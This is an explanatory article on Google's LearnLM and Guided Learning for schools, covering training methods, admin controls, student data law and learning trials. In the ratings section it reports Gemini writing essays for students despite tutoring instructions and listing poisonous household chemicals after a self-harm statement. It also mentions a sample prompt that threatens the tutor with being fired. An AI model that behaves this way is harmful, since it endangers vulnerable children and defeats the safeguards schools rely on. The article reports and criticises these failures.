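Developers normally train chatbots to present information, so the chatbots give full solutions by default. Google changes this partly with *system instructions*, text that a developer places before the conversation and that takes precedence over the user's later requests. *LearnLM* includes sample instructions for an algebra tutor to ask probing questions, offer hints without solving the problem, and encourage students who make errors. Another sample, for a programming course, includes a warning that the tutor will be fired for helping the student cheat.

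Guided Learning's instructions, according to Meares, direct Gemini to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous and to lead students towards a homework answer without supplying it. The mode grew out of Learning Coach, a Gem that Google released in 2024. Learning Coach's users liked having help with concepts, but they didn't want to learn how to write elaborate prompts to get it.

Heymans (2025) acknowledged in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that better prompting alone had not produced a meaningful learning tool, so Google began training models for the purpose. One difficulty is that teaching instructions are vaguer than most. A computer can check whether a summary is under 100 words, but deciding whether a hint gave away too much takes judgement.

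The first LearnLM, described in May 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. Google took a Gemini model that had finished its standard training and trained it further on tutoring examples, some written by people and some generated by AI. Schools and software companies then told Google that no single definition of good teaching could fit every age, subject and culture. Training a model further for each product was also expensive, and the result soon went out of date as the underlying models improved.

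By December 2024, the team had changed its method so that each example conversation began with an instruction describing how the tutor taught in that conversation. For instance, a conversation in which the tutor gave one hint after each wrong answer would begin with an instruction to do that. The model learned to predict the tutor's messages with the help of these instructions. It would have learned to ignore a general instruction such as "be a good tutor", because that would fit almost any conversation.

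In the next stage, human raters labelled how well each of the model's replies followed its teaching instruction. Google used these labels to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the ratings. It then trained the main model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. In the equation example, if the instruction was to let students find their own mistakes, a reply asking the student to test x = 9 should score better than one revealing that x = 17. The team found this stage much more effective than the example conversations alone, because raters could notice small differences in how a reply carried out an instruction.

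Google mixed the teaching data into Gemini's general training at each stage, partly to keep the model from losing other abilities, such as factual accuracy, while it learned to tutor. This also meant that a single model could act as a tutor or an ordinary chatbot, depending on its instructions. A student who switches off Guided Learning may therefore be talking to the same model without the teaching instructions.

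Educators with tutoring experience also tested the finished model by playing students in 49 scenarios, and other educators compared the transcripts. These reviewers preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was based on, by 13% on the paper's scale of preference strength. This comparison is the most informative because the two models differed mainly in the teaching data. The educators who had played the students showed no substantial preference between the two models.

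A similar split appeared in the 2025 arena. Reviewers favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro over its rivals in 73.2% of the match-ups that didn't end in a tie. But when the educators playing students judged which model helped them reach their learning goals, Gemini tied with a version of ChatGPT. One of them wrote of ChatGPT, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it." These were adults imagining how a teenager would feel, and newer models have since surpassed all those tested. Still, the results suggest that the qualities experts value in a tutor are not always the ones that would make a student choose it.

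LearnLM is no longer a separate model for schools to use, because Google built its abilities into Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Google's LearnLM page now describes them as available directly in Gemini. The page still gives Gemini 2.5 as its example, although Guided Learning had moved to Gemini 3.0 Pro by November 2025. That change happened in the middle of a school trial in Sierra Leone. A teacher who tests Guided Learning at the start of term therefore can't assume that it will respond the same way at the end.

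### When a student just wants the answer

A student with nine more equations to solve at ten at night may not want to answer Guided Learning's questions about each one. The student can turn it off, open an ordinary Gemini chat, or type the equation into Google Search on the same laptop. In August 2025, Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* listed the easy switch back to direct answers among its key points. The starter prompts may make getting those answers even quicker because they load the assignment into Gemini, so the student doesn't have to copy it out.

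Google's researchers wrote in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* that a teacher's questions work partly because students trust and respect the teacher. Students tend to treat an AI system more like a service, which leaves less room for productive struggle. Without a person to guide them, they may take a shortcut. If so, better hints won't solve the problem, because they only help students who stay long enough to read them.

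In Guided Learning, system instructions outrank the student's requests, so typing "just tell me" shouldn't be enough to get the solution. The instructions don't affect a chat in another tab, however. *LearnLM*'s scenarios require an AI tutor in a classroom to follow the school's instructions whatever the student says, but give a tutor for someone studying alone some freedom to give in. Homework doesn't fit neatly into either case, because the school sets it but the student does it alone.

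Google's main evidence on whether students use AI to avoid thinking comes from the Sierra Leone trial. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) raised this concern and wrote that the data suggested Google's approach was working. Google counted students as trying to build understanding or skills in 91.4% of their conversations, and Gemini gave direct solutions in only about 2% of its messages.

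*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the technical report by Google and its research partner Fab AI, states in an appendix that all student accounts in the trial ran only with Guided Learning on, so students couldn't leave the mode. They also worked in pairs during maths lessons, on tasks that teachers had prepared, while the teacher walked around the room. These are sensible conditions for a lesson, but they mean the trial's figures can't show how many students would stay in the mode at home, where they could leave it.

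The counting method may also make answer-seeking look rarer than it was. An AI model sorted the conversations by the student's goal, and the researchers weighted each one by its length. A conversation in which a pair worked through a problem over 40 messages therefore counted 20 times as much as one in which a student asked for the answer, got a question back and gave up after two messages.

Answer-seeking fell from 25.1% of activity in the first week of the trial to 6.3% in the last. Ghahramani took a similar fall as proof that students wanted to understand how to reach the answers. That may be true of many of them, but some may have learned that asking for the answer didn't work. An ordinary account, with the switch available, would be a better test of the two explanations.

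*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a smaller British trial in which LearnLM tutored students aged 13 to 15 through a maths platform while a human tutor supervised it. An adult was involved in both trials, so neither tested a student using Guided Learning alone, with an ordinary chatbot one click away, as is usual with homework.

For lessons, Google offers schools the Chromebook screen lock, subject to the licence and device limits already described. Heymans also mentioned a Guided Learning link that teachers can post in Classroom. She presented it as a convenient way for students to start in the right mode, not as a way to keep them there. The trial's account setting would be more useful for homework than either because it applied to the account itself, though it wouldn't cover a student's personal account.

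Rojas reported in November that Google plans to test Guided Learning in Search at selected American schools. Students there who leave Gemini for Search, where they already go for quick answers, might then get guiding questions in both places. That could make Guided Learning harder to avoid, though students could still turn to other companies' chatbots.

Google also suggests changing how schools assess students. Gomes and Ibrahim (2025) wrote in *AI and learning* that AI learning tools must not offer a shortcut, and proposed using more in-class debates, portfolio projects and oral examinations, which AI can't easily replicate. A student who has copied the solutions to ten equations would struggle if a teacher asked how to solve an eleventh. But questioning 28 students for five minutes each takes 140 minutes, and students who put together a portfolio at home can take the same shortcuts as with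 homework.

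## Who controls the tools, and what happens to students' data?

The administrator of a school's Google accounts has most of the control over Gemini. Google sets the defaults and decides which features each age group can use. Administrators choose which students get the tools, and teachers choose how to use them in lessons. Parents have almost no controls of their own on a school account, even for a six-year-old.

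### Was Gemini on by default in August?

The Gemini tab's setting was on by default, but the tab stayed hidden unless the school had also turned on the chatbot or Gemini Notebook. This is why accounts of the August expansion disagree. Torney, who runs AI assessments at Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, wrote in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that Google had switched Gemini on by default for many K-12 accounts. Google emphasized that it was opening the tab only to students who already had access to its AI.

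According to Google's help page for administrators, *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, the tab is on by default for all ages. As late as March 2026, it was on by default only for users aged 18 and over. The chatbot has a separate setting. According to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, it is on by default only for users over 18, so an administrator has to turn it on for younger students. What students could use in August depended on the settings their school had already chosen.

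| School's settings for under-18s before August | Result from 10 August |
|---|---|
| Gemini app and Gemini Notebook both off | No tab |
| At least one of them on, and Gemini in Classroom never switched off | The tab appears without any action by the school |
| At least one of them on, but Gemini in Classroom switched off | No tab until an administrator turns it on |

So a school that had allowed Gemini Notebook for a single history project got the tab too, unless someone acted to stop it.

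Google had been loosening its rules on student access to Gemini for two years. In November 2024, it let administrators turn the chatbot on for students aged 13 and over (*Expanding access to the Gemini app for teen students in education*, 2024). It dropped the age limit in June 2025 and told schools that it would turn on Gemini and NotebookLM for existing customers who didn't opt out by 1 August. *Google Workspace for K-12*, from LHRIC, a New York technology service for school districts, reproduces that notice. According to Torney, Google didn't follow through that year.

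Microsoft and Anthropic are more cautious with children. Jiang (2026) reported in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school students and unavailable to those under 13, while Anthropic bars minors from Claude. Google plans to turn its AI off by default for K-12 accounts in 2027, but schools that keep it off will also lose Google Search, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*.

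### What administrators can change

Administrators sort accounts into organizational units, which work like folders, and can give each unit different settings. A school could turn Gemini on for year 11 and off for year 7. It can also create groups that cut across the units, such as a single class. Group settings override unit settings, so if a school turns Gemini off for year 7 but on for its coding club, year 7 students in the club will have it.

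The default under-18 label in primary and secondary schools also applies to teachers, so they cannot use the adult functions until an administrator relabels them. If an adult is relabelled as under 18 by mistake, the administrator has 30 days to reverse the change before Google begins deleting the person's data from services closed to under-18s.

There are only two labels, so a five-year-old and a 17-year-old get the same version of Gemini. Common Sense Media (2026) criticized this in a January review of the school version. The organization also found that administrators couldn't block particular subjects, such as mental health, without turning off the whole chatbot. Similarly, when Google (2025) opened image generation to students of all ages in December 2025, it referred administrators to the switch for the entire Gemini app.

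Turning Gemini off doesn't remove AI from Google Search. Even if a school blocks the chatbot and enforces SafeSearch, the filter for explicit content, students can still get AI Overviews or use AI Mode, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026). In autumn 2026, schools had no setting that removed the AI answers but kept ordinary search results. Google offers AI Overviews to under-18s on school accounts only in some countries.

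### What teachers and parents can decide

Teachers can decide whether to assign an AI activity and which materials it uses, but Google lets only administrators turn the service on or off, although Common Sense Media's review says in one place that teachers can. A teacher who wants a class to work without Gemini can ask the administrator to put the students in a group where it is switched off.

Parents can turn Gemini off through Family Link, Google's tool for supervising children's accounts, but only on an eligible personal account. For a school account, they have to ask the school. An administrator could turn Gemini off for one child by moving the child's account to a separate unit, though Google's settings don't require the school to agree.

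Google requires schools to get consent from the parents of under-18s for Additional Services, which include Search, YouTube and Maps, but not for all its services. Additional Services are off by default in primary and secondary schools, and administrators must reconfirm every year that they have consent, according to Google's *Manage access to additional services for users designated as under 18*. They do this by clicking a button, which doesn't prove that any parent consented.

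For Core Services, such as Gmail and Classroom, Google lets the school either give consent itself or get it from parents. Gemini was an Additional Service for teenagers in November 2024 and is now a Core Service. The change gave students stronger data protection but also meant that Google's terms no longer required schools to ask parents before turning Gemini on.

### What Google records and who can read it

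Google saves conversations in the Gemini app for 18 months by default. Administrators can change the period to 3 or 36 months, or turn the history off. Students can't change this setting, but some schools let them delete individual conversations.

When conversation history is off, students can't return to earlier conversations, and Gemini loses its connection to other Workspace apps. Google may still keep each conversation for up to 72 hours to run the service. Conversations from before the change stay until their original retention period ends, so a school can't delete them just by changing the setting.

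Administrators can search students' Gemini conversations and export them with Vault, Google's tool for finding and keeping records. Common Sense Media noted in January that teachers couldn't do this unless they were also administrators. That is still true of ordinary Gemini chats, though teachers can now read the transcripts of notebooks and Guided Learning activities they assign.

Schools may have these records without anyone reading them. Common Sense Media found that administrators had little ability to monitor conversations and got no useful alerts about worrying ones. A school could therefore have a transcript of a student describing being in danger and not discover it until someone searches for it months later.

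The record includes more than conversations, because study notebooks also draw on quiz results and teachers get insights. The 18-month setting applies to conversations, so schools should ask Google how long it keeps quiz results and insights. An old summary of a student's trouble with fractions could mislead a new teacher long after the student has learned them.

In November 2026, Google also began adding a saved history to Search on school accounts. The history can include searches, AI responses, uploaded images and files, voice recordings and a general location, according to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*. Torney says the new settings are on unless someone opts out. Administrators can stop Search from personalizing recommendations for under-18s, but Search still saves their history unless administrators turn off the "Search and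 Assistant" service or students turn off the history themselves.

### What Google promises

Google promises that people won't review the chats and files in Gemini and Gemini Notebook on school accounts, and that it won't use them to train AI models. The full wording is slightly narrower, ruling out training "outside their domain without permission", where a domain is the school's own set of accounts. Under Google's ordinary consumer terms, reviewers may read Gemini chats and Google may use them to improve its products. A student who switches to a personal account on the same laptop therefore loses these protections.

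Even with the promise about human review, Google support staff can view Gemini data while solving a technical problem, according to Google's *2025 launch guide* (2025). Google offers records of this access only to schools with Education Plus or the Teaching and Learning add-on.

Google keeps advertising out of Core Services and says it doesn't use K-12 users' personal information to target ads in any service, including Search and YouTube. That doesn't rule out untargeted ads outside Core Services. Google can use information from Additional Services to improve them and develop new ones, but it doesn't use personal information from Core Services this way. It says it won't train generative AI on the new Search history.

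In a guide for families, Google says, "We do not build student profiles." This is hard to reconcile with the personalized recommendations in Search, which can use a student's past science questions to tailor an explanation. Google may mean only that it doesn't build profiles for advertisers, or that the promise covers only Core Services, but a parent could reasonably read the statement more broadly.

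### American law

Two federal laws matter most, and they apply to different parties. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) applies to schools that receive federal education funding. It gives parents the right to see their child's education records and ask for corrections. Schools generally need a parent's consent before disclosing identifiable information from those records. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or enter higher education.

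Schools can usually share records with Google without asking each parent because FERPA has an exception for "school officials", which can include a contractor. The contractor must do work the school would otherwise give its own staff and can't use the records for other purposes, and the school must keep direct control over how the contractor uses them. Google's promise not to train its models on students' chats matters legally as well as commercially, because a school would find it much harder to rely on the exception if Google used the chats to build products for other customers.

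FERPA covers records that relate directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. A saved Gemini conversation under a student's name probably qualifies. If so, parents could ask to read it, and the school would have up to 45 days to comply. Parents can complain to the Department of Education about a violation, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that individuals can't sue under FERPA.

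The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) normally requires a company to get verifiable consent from a parent before it knowingly collects personal information online from a child under 13. Guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, lets a school consent in the parents' place if the company uses the information only for education. A district can therefore give a class of ten-year-olds access to Gemini without getting a consent form from each family.

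The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate parental consent to share a child's information with third parties unless the service depends on that sharing, and the FTC said that training AI systems doesn't qualify for this exception. Companies must have a written policy on how long they keep children's information, and they can't keep it indefinitely. The amended rule also covers biometric identifiers such as voiceprints.

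The amended rule didn't settle the question of school consent, which still rests on guidance. The FTC had proposed an explicit exception for schools but left it out of the final version, partly because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA. In a 2023 case against Edmodo, an online classroom service, the FTC made clear that a company can't simply pass its own COPPA duties on to schools and teachers.

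Google's *Quickstart Guide to Gemini for Education and Gemini Notebook for Admins* (2026) says the tools "support compliance" with both laws, meaning that schools can comply while using them. A school could still break the law by, for example, giving a student's chats to someone who has no right to see them.

State law can be stricter. According to LHRIC, Google's Additional Services, including YouTube and Translate, have been off for students in New York since March 2025 because they don't comply with the state's education privacy law. Gemini and Gemini Notebook are Core Services, so this ban doesn't cover them.

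### Europe and Poland

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, the school is normally the *controller*, which decides why and how to use students' data. For Core Services, Google is a *processor* that acts on the school's instructions. State schools usually rely on their public duty to educate instead of parental consent, because families can't freely refuse a tool that the whole class has to use. If the risks to students are high, the school must assess them before it starts using the tool.

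A school also needs a legal basis for sharing any data that Google uses for its own purposes. In January 2024, Denmark's data protection authority ordered 53 municipalities to change their use of Google's school products because they had no such basis for some of the data they shared. The order came before Gemini reached younger students, but the same question of legal basis arises when a school adds AI to those products.

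When an online service relies on a child's own consent, the GDPR sets the minimum age at 16 and lets countries lower it to 13. Poland has kept it at 16. Schools normally decide whether their students use Gemini at school, so the consent rule doesn't set a minimum age for using it there.

Google offers Gemini in Classroom worldwide in the languages that both Classroom and Gemini support, which include Polish. Polish students under 18 can use the Gemini tab, the chatbot with Guided Learning, image generation, and Gemini Notebook with its quizzes and flashcards if their school turns on the services. The adults-only limits on other functions apply in Poland, and Gemini in the Chrome browser is available only to adults in the United States. Google doesn't expect to bring the new Search history settings to Poland or the rest of the European Economic Area until 2027. Whether under-18s can use AI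 Overviews depends on the country, so Polish administrators can check Google's current list.

### Independent ratings of Gemini for young people

Common Sense Media has published most of the independent assessments, and its verdicts have become harsher. In August 2024 it rated the teen version of Gemini "low risk", citing its extra safeguards, according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024). Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) gave a worse verdict on both the teen and under-13 versions. The table adds its two tests from 2026.

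| Date | Product | Type of account | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Gemini for teens | Consumer | Low risk |
| September 2025 | Gemini for teens and for under-13s | Consumer | High risk |
| January 2026 | Gemini K-12 | School | High risk |
| July 2026 | AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search | Consumer | Unacceptable risk |

The January 2026 review is the most relevant to schools. Testers held short and long conversations with the chatbot, some on accounts marked as under 18. They covered 13 mental health topics, along with schoolwork, sexual content, drugs and teachers' tasks. Gemini often recognized a clear statement of distress but missed signs spread over a longer conversation. In one test it responded appropriately to a statement about self-harm, then listed poisonous household chemicals in the next exchange.

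The testers also found that Gemini wrote essays and completed worksheets with Guided Learning switched on. The mode can therefore fail even when a student stays in it, which weakens Google's central argument for giving the tool to children. The testers thought the mode's method of teaching through questions was promising when students engaged with it.

The same review rated Gemini "low risk" on data and praised its privacy protections. Google had already advertised a privacy seal from Common Sense Media in its 2025 launch guide. A school that saw only the seal might take it as approval of the whole product, though a chatbot that protects privacy can still give a child dangerous advice.

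The review gives examples of failures but not the number of conversations the testers held or how often Gemini failed, so readers can't tell from it how likely a student is to get a harmful answer. Google has also updated the model since then. According to Jiang, Google defends the Gemini tab by saying that it ties students' work to course materials and relies on effective teaching practices and safety measures. Besides the stricter content rules, under-18s get an introduction to using AI responsibly and an automatic check of the first factual answer. These measures may help with schoolwork, but they don't address the finding about long conversations on mental health.

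The July test of Search covered more than 2,600 interactions on accounts set to ages 11 and 15. Grabenstein (2026), in *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*, reported that AI Overviews missed 29% of explicit statements about suicide and half of the indirect ones. AI Mode completed all 180 homework assignments the testers gave it.

Google replied that the test used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" and that it couldn't reproduce many of the answers. The first objection is fair about everyday risk, because the testers were looking for failures rather than sampling children's ordinary searches. But a child in crisis may well write something ambiguous, so such queries are worth testing. The testers used consumer accounts, but The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google’s AI Search poses an “unacceptable risk”* reports that Google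 confirmed the AI experience in Search is the same for all users. Schools where students can use these functions therefore have reason to take the results seriously.

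## Do students learn more with AI tutors of this kind?

Students learned more maths with Guided Learning in Google's Sierra Leone trial, where teachers ran the lessons and students' accounts kept them in that mode. In June 2026, Kirtikar and Walport made a broader claim to schools, that Guided Learning "is proven to drive positive learning outcomes". The evidence Google offers on its LearnLM page is the same trial. Independent researchers have mostly studied other companies' chatbots, and their results range from clear gains to clear losses.

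### The British trial with Eedi

Eedi is an online maths platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use in lessons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools, who used the platform for an hour a week over seven weeks in May and June 2025. Google and Eedi designed, ran and reported the trial themselves.

When students got the first question of a unit wrong, they received help and tried again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a pre-written hint and 74 to get a live chat. The platform then randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, supervised by a tutor who could approve, edit or replace every message.

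| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, with a tutor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right at some point in the unit after getting help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The bottom row is the best evidence of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead, so there may be no real difference. Its 10-point lead over the hints is much more certain. Supervised LearnLM therefore did about as well as a qualified teacher working alone. Eedi went further in its press release, saying that the combination of AI and human supervision "outperforms" human-only support.

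The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged and found only five factual errors. Their most common reason for editing a message was pacing, which accounted for 44.3% of the edits, or about one message in nine. LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had understood the point or lost patience. "Quite often the students just got frustrated," one tutor said. A student using Guided Learning at home has nobody to make those edits.

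LearnLM also had information that Guided Learning often has to infer from the conversation. Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and the platform gave the model the student's wrong answer and the misconception that usually lies behind it.

Because the same students moved between human and AI sessions, the trial can't show how a term with LearnLM would affect their learning. The comparison may also understate LearnLM's effect. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from its drafts, and they may have used those methods when tutoring alone.

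### The Sierra Leone trial

*Teaching with Gemini* is Google's first published report from a series of trials of Guided Learning itself. Fab AI led the evaluation, and Google.org and the Gates Foundation supported the trial. It enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classrooms to use Guided Learning in place of some ordinary teaching, in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks. The other classrooms kept their normal lessons.

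The trial's tests are one of its strengths. Google hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write them, and the company scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. By the final test, the Guided Learning classrooms were 0.258 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

The true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488. The estimate also depends on adjusting for students' starting scores. Without that adjustment, *Teaching with Gemini* reports a gain of 0.216, which is not statistically significant. The adjustment is normal practice and makes this comparison fairer, because the Guided Learning group started about 0.17 standard deviations behind.

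The average also combines very different results by grade. Grade 8 students gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while grade 7 students did 0.08 standard deviations worse than their comparison group. Only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, so the loss is weak evidence of harm. But Google had planned to analyze each grade separately, and the trial offers little support for using Guided Learning with younger students.

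Students who were already good at maths benefited most. According to the report's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Google acknowledged this gap and said that better models alone wouldn't fix it.

Ghahramani described the overall gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks, but this doesn't mean that students covered more than a year of the syllabus. The conversion is based on students in low- and middle-income countries and implies that they typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. Where students normally learn faster, the same effect would equal fewer months. The comparison students' scores in this trial rose by only 0.007 standard deviations between the two tests, so Guided Learning might add less in a school where ordinary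 lessons work better.

It's also hard to separate Gemini's effect from that of the rest of the package. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but only the Guided Learning classrooms had tablets or computers, pair work and lessons built around a class discussion. Local staff charged the devices and fixed technical problems. The report describes the teachers' work as being as essential as Gemini, which is a more modest claim than Google's "proven".

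### Google's other studies

Google's May 2026 blog post *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* presented the Sierra Leone result alongside a study of the Don Bosco schools in northern Italy. Google gathered data from 700 educators with 9,000 students through surveys, focus groups and records of more than 560 teaching activities. Teachers reported that 80% to 99% of students in each class mastered the planned skills, and that they themselves spent 70% less time on administration.

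Google described no comparison group in Italy, so readers can't tell how many students would have mastered the same skills without Gemini. The teachers also judged the results of their own lessons. Their reports may be a fair guide to whether they liked the tools, but aren't evidence that students learned more.

Google has also tested Learn Your Way, an experimental tool that adapts a textbook to the student and adds quizzes and feedback. In a trial by Heldreth and colleagues, 58 American high school students studied neuroscience with either the tool or an ordinary digital textbook. The Learn Your Way group scored higher both immediately afterward and three to seven days later. The later test makes the trial more useful than most studies of its size, but the researchers didn't test the tool's features separately. A quiz with feedback helps people remember a text even without AI, so the quizzes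 might explain the gain.

### Why a score earned with AI doesn't measure learning

In this invented example, three students can each solve 4 out of 10 equations alone. They practise in different ways and then take two tests without help.

| How the student practises | Alone, before | During practice | Alone, same day | Alone, three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a chatbot's answers | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
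| Works from the textbook | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Follows an AI tutor's hints | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The student who copies can already solve four equations and takes the chatbot's answers to the other six. Three of those answers are right, so the student's practice score rises from 4 to 7 although the student has learned nothing. The textbook student has learned to solve one more equation but scores two marks lower.

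A same-day test without AI ranks those two correctly. The student with the AI tutor also scores well ahead on it, but three weeks later has forgotten two of the three new methods and is level with the textbook student. A delayed test measures how much of the learning lasted, which matters more for an exam in June than a good score at the end of the lesson.

### The Turkish experiment

The best-known independent experiment found this kind of split between practice and test. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students either no AI or one of two chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Most of the researchers were at the University of Pennsylvania, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025.

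The experiment ran in autumn 2023 in about 50 maths classes in grades 9 to 11 (ages roughly 14 to 17). In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam with very similar problems without any aids. The three groups differed only in the practice period. One had books and notes, another had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the last had a tutor version that gave hints but not the answer.

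The team's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores. The table converts them to percentages.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Tutor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor version scored 127% higher. On the exam, which students took without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that had never had it. Those who had used the tutor version scored about the same as that group, so their practice gains did not carry over to the exam.

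One possible explanation was that the ordinary chatbot had taught students mistakes. The most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked it this ten times for each problem, it was right only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, they should have done worst on the exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, by far the more common kind. But practice scores fell sharply on the problems the chatbot tended to get wrong, as they would if students were copying.

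The researchers concluded that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the work that would have prepared them for the exam. Current models are far more accurate at school maths than GPT-4 was in 2023, which would raise the practice scores but wouldn't help students understand the correct answers they copy. The students also misjudged the effect. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor version thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

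The chatbot designed to give hints avoided nearly all the harm, which is encouraging for Google. But it had advantages that Guided Learning lacks. Teachers had supplied the solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes, and staff in the room kept students off other websites. Even with this help, the exam results were precise enough to rule out a benefit as large as the one in Sierra Leone. The experiment was short, with an exam at the end of each session, so it can't show what a year of using either chatbot would do.

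### Other trials with school-age students

The most careful recent search for such trials is Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 10 November 2026), which found 52 studies strong enough to show cause and effect. Of these, 42 tested tools for students, and only five of the 42 took place in American schools.

The largest and most sobering of those five studies, by Oreopoulos and colleagues, covered 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 on a maths practice platform. Some of them had an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. The tutor slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions, and it didn't improve their overall results on a later test. It did help with one practised item when students had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, perhaps because that rule gave them a reason to use the hints to learn.

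In England, Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 students aged 14 and 15 study two texts by using a chatbot, taking notes or doing both. The students who only used the chatbot understood and remembered the least, yet they preferred it and thought it had helped them more. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model by now, but a newer one wouldn't necessarily make students select and rephrase ideas, as note-taking requires.

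Other trials were more positive. Kao and colleagues tested ChatGPT's Study Mode, OpenAI's equivalent of Guided Learning, with 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan. Students who used Study Mode scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than both those who got feedback from classmates and those who got no extra help. This is probably the closest independent test of the idea behind Guided Learning, but it was a small trial of a different product.

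In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues tested after-school English classes in which teachers guided secondary students in using Microsoft Copilot. The gains were just over 0.2 standard deviations, close to those in Sierra Leone, where teachers also ran the sessions. Some of the gains in Nigeria may have come from the extra hours of English.

Two American studies looked at Coursemojo, which builds AI questions and feedback into reading and writing lessons. Its users scored about 8 points higher than comparison students on their state reading tests in one study, which covered 2,045 sixth-graders, and about 10.5 points higher in the other, which covered 2,771. State tests are a good measure because students take them without the tool. But the researchers didn't assign the tool at random, so the schools that used it may have differed in other ways. In one study, a second reading test also showed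 no significant difference.

Chung, Bastani and colleagues tested a more specific design choice over five months with 770 Taiwanese high school students learning to program. Everyone had the same AI tutor, but half got practice problems in an order that adapted to how they were working. That group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam without AI. Bastani told the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that this might equal six to nine months of learning, though she said a precise conversion was difficult. At that rate, Google's 0.258 would equal about 10 to 15 months, compared with Google's own estimate of 14 to 20. The trial can't show whether the tutor itself helped, since both groups had it.

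### Does holding back the answer help?

The Turkish experiment supports the idea of productive struggle, but Cao and colleagues found the opposite with 199 American college students. Students who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better on the later test than those who first got encouragement and hints, even though the students given hints put in more mental effort and felt more independent.

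Fütterer and colleagues gave 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 either ordinary ChatGPT or versions with added prompts about motivation or study strategies, and the groups learned about the same amount. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the help may matter more than its style. The Turkish tutor had teachers' notes on each problem, while the German versions added general advice and left the lesson content unchanged. If Walker and colleagues are right, a Guided Learning activity that includes a teacher's worked examples should do better than one that a student starts with only a question.

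What students want from the chatbot may matter even more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those who could use any AI tool scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. These students used an ordinary chatbot without Guided Learning's restrictions.

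Most of the students who used AI had it explain things, and their gains lasted. About 9% mainly had it do the writing, and their essays lost their advantage a week later, when they wrote without it. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so the less interested ones may have been more likely to hand over the writing. They were also undergraduates who knew that a test was coming and that their pay depended on it, so younger students doing ordinary homework might choose differently.

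Data from ALEKS, an American maths platform, suggest that many students paste problems into chatbots instead of solving them. Rismanchian and colleagues compared text problems with problems built around graphs, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of getting text problems right fell by about 25% relative to graph problems.

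Rismanchian told FutureEd's *From the Field* that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. The study covers 3.2 million interactions, but it wasn't an experiment, so something else could have made text problems harder for students over those years. Still, it is one of the few studies of students who were free to use any chatbot they liked, as they are at home.

### What the averages leave out

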